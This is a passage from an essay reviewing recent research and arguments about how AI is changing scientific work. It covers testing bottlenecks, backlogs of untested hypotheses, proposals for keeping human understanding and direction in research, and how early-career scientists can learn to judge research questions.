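So far, AI has probably helped most with γ. For example, a team looking for a molecule that binds to a protein might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success with each test, so it would need about 10,000 tests. A model that raises the chance to 1 in 100 would reduce that to about 100 tests. The team would still have to run them, and someone would have to choose between a more effective molecule and a safer one.

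The formula may understate how much slow stages limit research. Because it multiplies the four terms, a hundredfold gain in γ raises productivity a hundredfold however slow the other stages are. But many projects have to finish one stage before starting the next. If a project takes two months of thinking and ten months of laboratory work, AI that did all the thinking instantly would shorten it by only a sixth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl cite a similar calculation by the economist Chad Jones, in which unlimited automation of all mental work would raise a country's output by only 50%, because the remaining work would still limit output.

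The model assumes that human judgement will stay important for about ten years, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. One of the chapter's examples of what AI finds hard is already out of date. The chapter compared AI's score of 54.2% on the second set of ARC puzzles with 60% for an individual person, and predicted that some human lead would persist across a wide range of fields. Within months, the best AI systems had matched typical members of the public on the games in the next ARC test. A study by Cavalli, cited in the chapter, is better evidence. It found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, because they needed people to check and interpret its predictions.

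### More ideas than anyone can test

Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI's work.

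These are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. The team also didn't study whether the waiting hypotheses were any good, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, so a longer list of them may not be progress.

Google DeepMind calls AI agents "conjecture machines" because they produce ideas much faster than anyone can test them. Even in mathematics, where computers can check proofs, people have to find time to understand them. DeBardeleben notes that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written after receiving about 4,000 open problems. People can also run short of attention in much smaller projects. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams logged 33 exchanges with AI. They accepted one result and recorded no decision on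 27.

Fields that need little laboratory work have the most to gain from AI. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines an analysis of 207,000 research sessions with scenarios. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output could rise by a factor of up to 15 or 16. Anthropic presents these as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

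Slow testing creates work for people in the laboratory, but that doesn't mean people should choose what to test. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two, using decades of experience, and Google's Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the AI's blocked the scarring. Google makes Co-Scientist and picked the story, and five drugs are far too few to show who chooses better in general. But the case shows that good AI judgement can be more valuable when testing is slow.

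DeBardeleben considers the same problem. If AI reasons well, it should make choosing and checking easier too, since both require reasoning. DeBardeleben replies that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority of an institution that answers for a decision. People can't supply a missing measurement by reasoning either, so only the need for authority gives them a special role, and they would have it because of their position rather than their ability.

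For now, people still mostly choose what to research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to suggest broad directions, but they usually supplied the specific research question themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. One reason may be that AI's ideas can be correct but uninteresting. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes using Claude to find uses in other fields for a set of exact calculations. He reports that the connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

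### A test meant to outlast human superiority

People who defend a human role by pointing to AI's current weaknesses will need a new argument whenever AI improves. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, avoid this problem by assuming that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They argue that one essential aim of science is for people to share a lasting understanding of the world, and that an archive of correct answers nobody can explain would not achieve it. They therefore propose a test with two parts for deciding what researchers may hand over to AI:

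- **Human understanding:** scientists must still be able to explain, defend and challenge the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction:** people who can be held accountable must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human aims.

Under this test, people could delegate a great deal to AI. For example, AI could search a well-organised literature, because researchers gain most of their understanding from putting the findings together. It could not replace an anthropologist who lives with a community, because the anthropologist learns through relationships with the people there.

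If AI finds a drug that succeeds in trials, Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use it before anybody can explain how it works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it. Scientists should label the finding "verified" rather than "understood" and try to explain it. Heidari and Mohseni would treat a proof that only a computer has checked in the same way. In an emergency, a democratic decision could suspend the requirement for understanding while the research is under way, but people would still set the direction.

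Perhaps the hardest case for the second part is an AI that can identify exactly what people value. It might choose research questions better than today's funders, who rarely consult the people their decisions affect. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an AI that can predict an election perfectly. Announcing its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. This is a good argument for letting people decide, but it doesn't show that they will decide well. If a committee takes a year to approve the question an AI would have chosen at once, patients may wait a year longer for a treatment. Heidari and Mohseni accept that human direction can be slow and biased, but still think people should direct research.

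Human direction could also become a formality, with people approving whatever AI recommends. To prevent this, Heidari's paper calls for a named researcher to answer for each question, give reasons for choosing it, and have real power to reject the AI's proposals. Heidari discloses that she wrote the paper's thesis and first draft without AI, but adopted Claude's suggested wording for the two-part test with minor changes. This seems acceptable by the paper's standards, since she chose the argument and can defend it. It also shows how much of the work AI could do while people remain in charge.

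Heidari and Mohseni's argument that people should keep a role is not a prediction that they will. They admit that AI companies also shape science and that scientists' norms don't bind those companies in the same way. A company that releases results before anyone understands them can move faster than a laboratory that follows the test. Funders and journals could reward understanding, but they would have to decide to do so.

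### Chess, marathons and the meaning of science

Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer draw more cheerful comparisons, with chess and running, in *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026). More people play chess now than before computers became unbeatable, and grandmasters use the programs as coaches. A Bugatti Chiron could cover a marathon in about 12 minutes, roughly a tenth of Sebastian Sawe's time in London, but nobody thinks this makes Sawe's run pointless. Kempes and Krakauer think people too often judge science only by its useful results, when it is also a pursuit of understanding.

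The comparison with chess and running works well for someone who studies black holes out of curiosity. It works less well for most medical research, because patients want a treatment and don't mind who finds it. Marathon organisers don't let cars compete, and chess tournaments ban computer help, but no such rule protects scientists. Taxpayers who fund research mainly for its results might pay less for research that people do for its own sake. Chess shows that people can keep enjoying an activity after machines surpass them, but not that they will keep their jobs or influence.

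Walker (2025), in *The Death Of The Scientist*, questions whether a machine could take over science. She thinks automation would seem inevitable if science were just a method of observing, forming hypotheses, testing and analysing. But she draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who denied that any universal scientific method exists, and she says most scientists invoke the method only when they write up their work. She also points out that AlphaFold can predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins but doesn't explain the physics of how they fold.

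This is a fair criticism of AlphaFold, but it doesn't apply to all AI. Mathematicians could understand, simplify and improve the idea in the unit distance proof. Walker may be right that science is more than a series of steps, but someone would still have to show that machines can't do the rest. If science is defined as something people do, an AI can't be a scientist, but it could still make the discoveries.

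### How would people learn to judge?

Any plan that leaves people in charge needs people who understand the research well enough to direct it. Scientists usually learn this by doing work for someone more senior. DeBardeleben gives the example of a junior scientist who runs a set of simulations and comes back with an interpretation. She learns from failed runs and messy data what normal results look like, so she can recognise a surprising one. If agents do this work, she may never get the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein think reliable intuition requires. In the imaginary laboratory with 10 hours of computing time, the efficient arrangement was for scientists to stop generating ideas, but this would be a poor arrangement if they learned to judge ideas by generating them.

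The evidence for this worry is still thin. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help later understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, and they saved no significant time. DeBardeleben cites payroll data showing a widening employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations AI affects most, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The researchers who analysed the data don't claim AI caused this. Neither study measured whether scientists become worse at choosing research questions.

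Scientists have also given up many skills without obvious harm, and few now do by hand the calculations their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that other people, such as the specialists who wrote the software, still understood the work, whereas AI can take over a task without anyone keeping the knowledge behind it. AI can also teach skills, as it does for chess players. But a chess program can show a player at once why a move was bad, and nobody can yet do that for a choice of research project.

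Google DeepMind suggests that science students may need periods of working without agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. Heidari and Mohseni would have early-career researchers do the core tasks themselves until they are competent. Examiners could then ask them to analyse data live or criticise an unfamiliar paper, which is easier than finding out whether they used AI at home. But a student who spends three months on an analysis that an agent could finish overnight will probably publish less than her rivals. Learning to do it herself could hurt her career unless universities stop counting papers when they hire.
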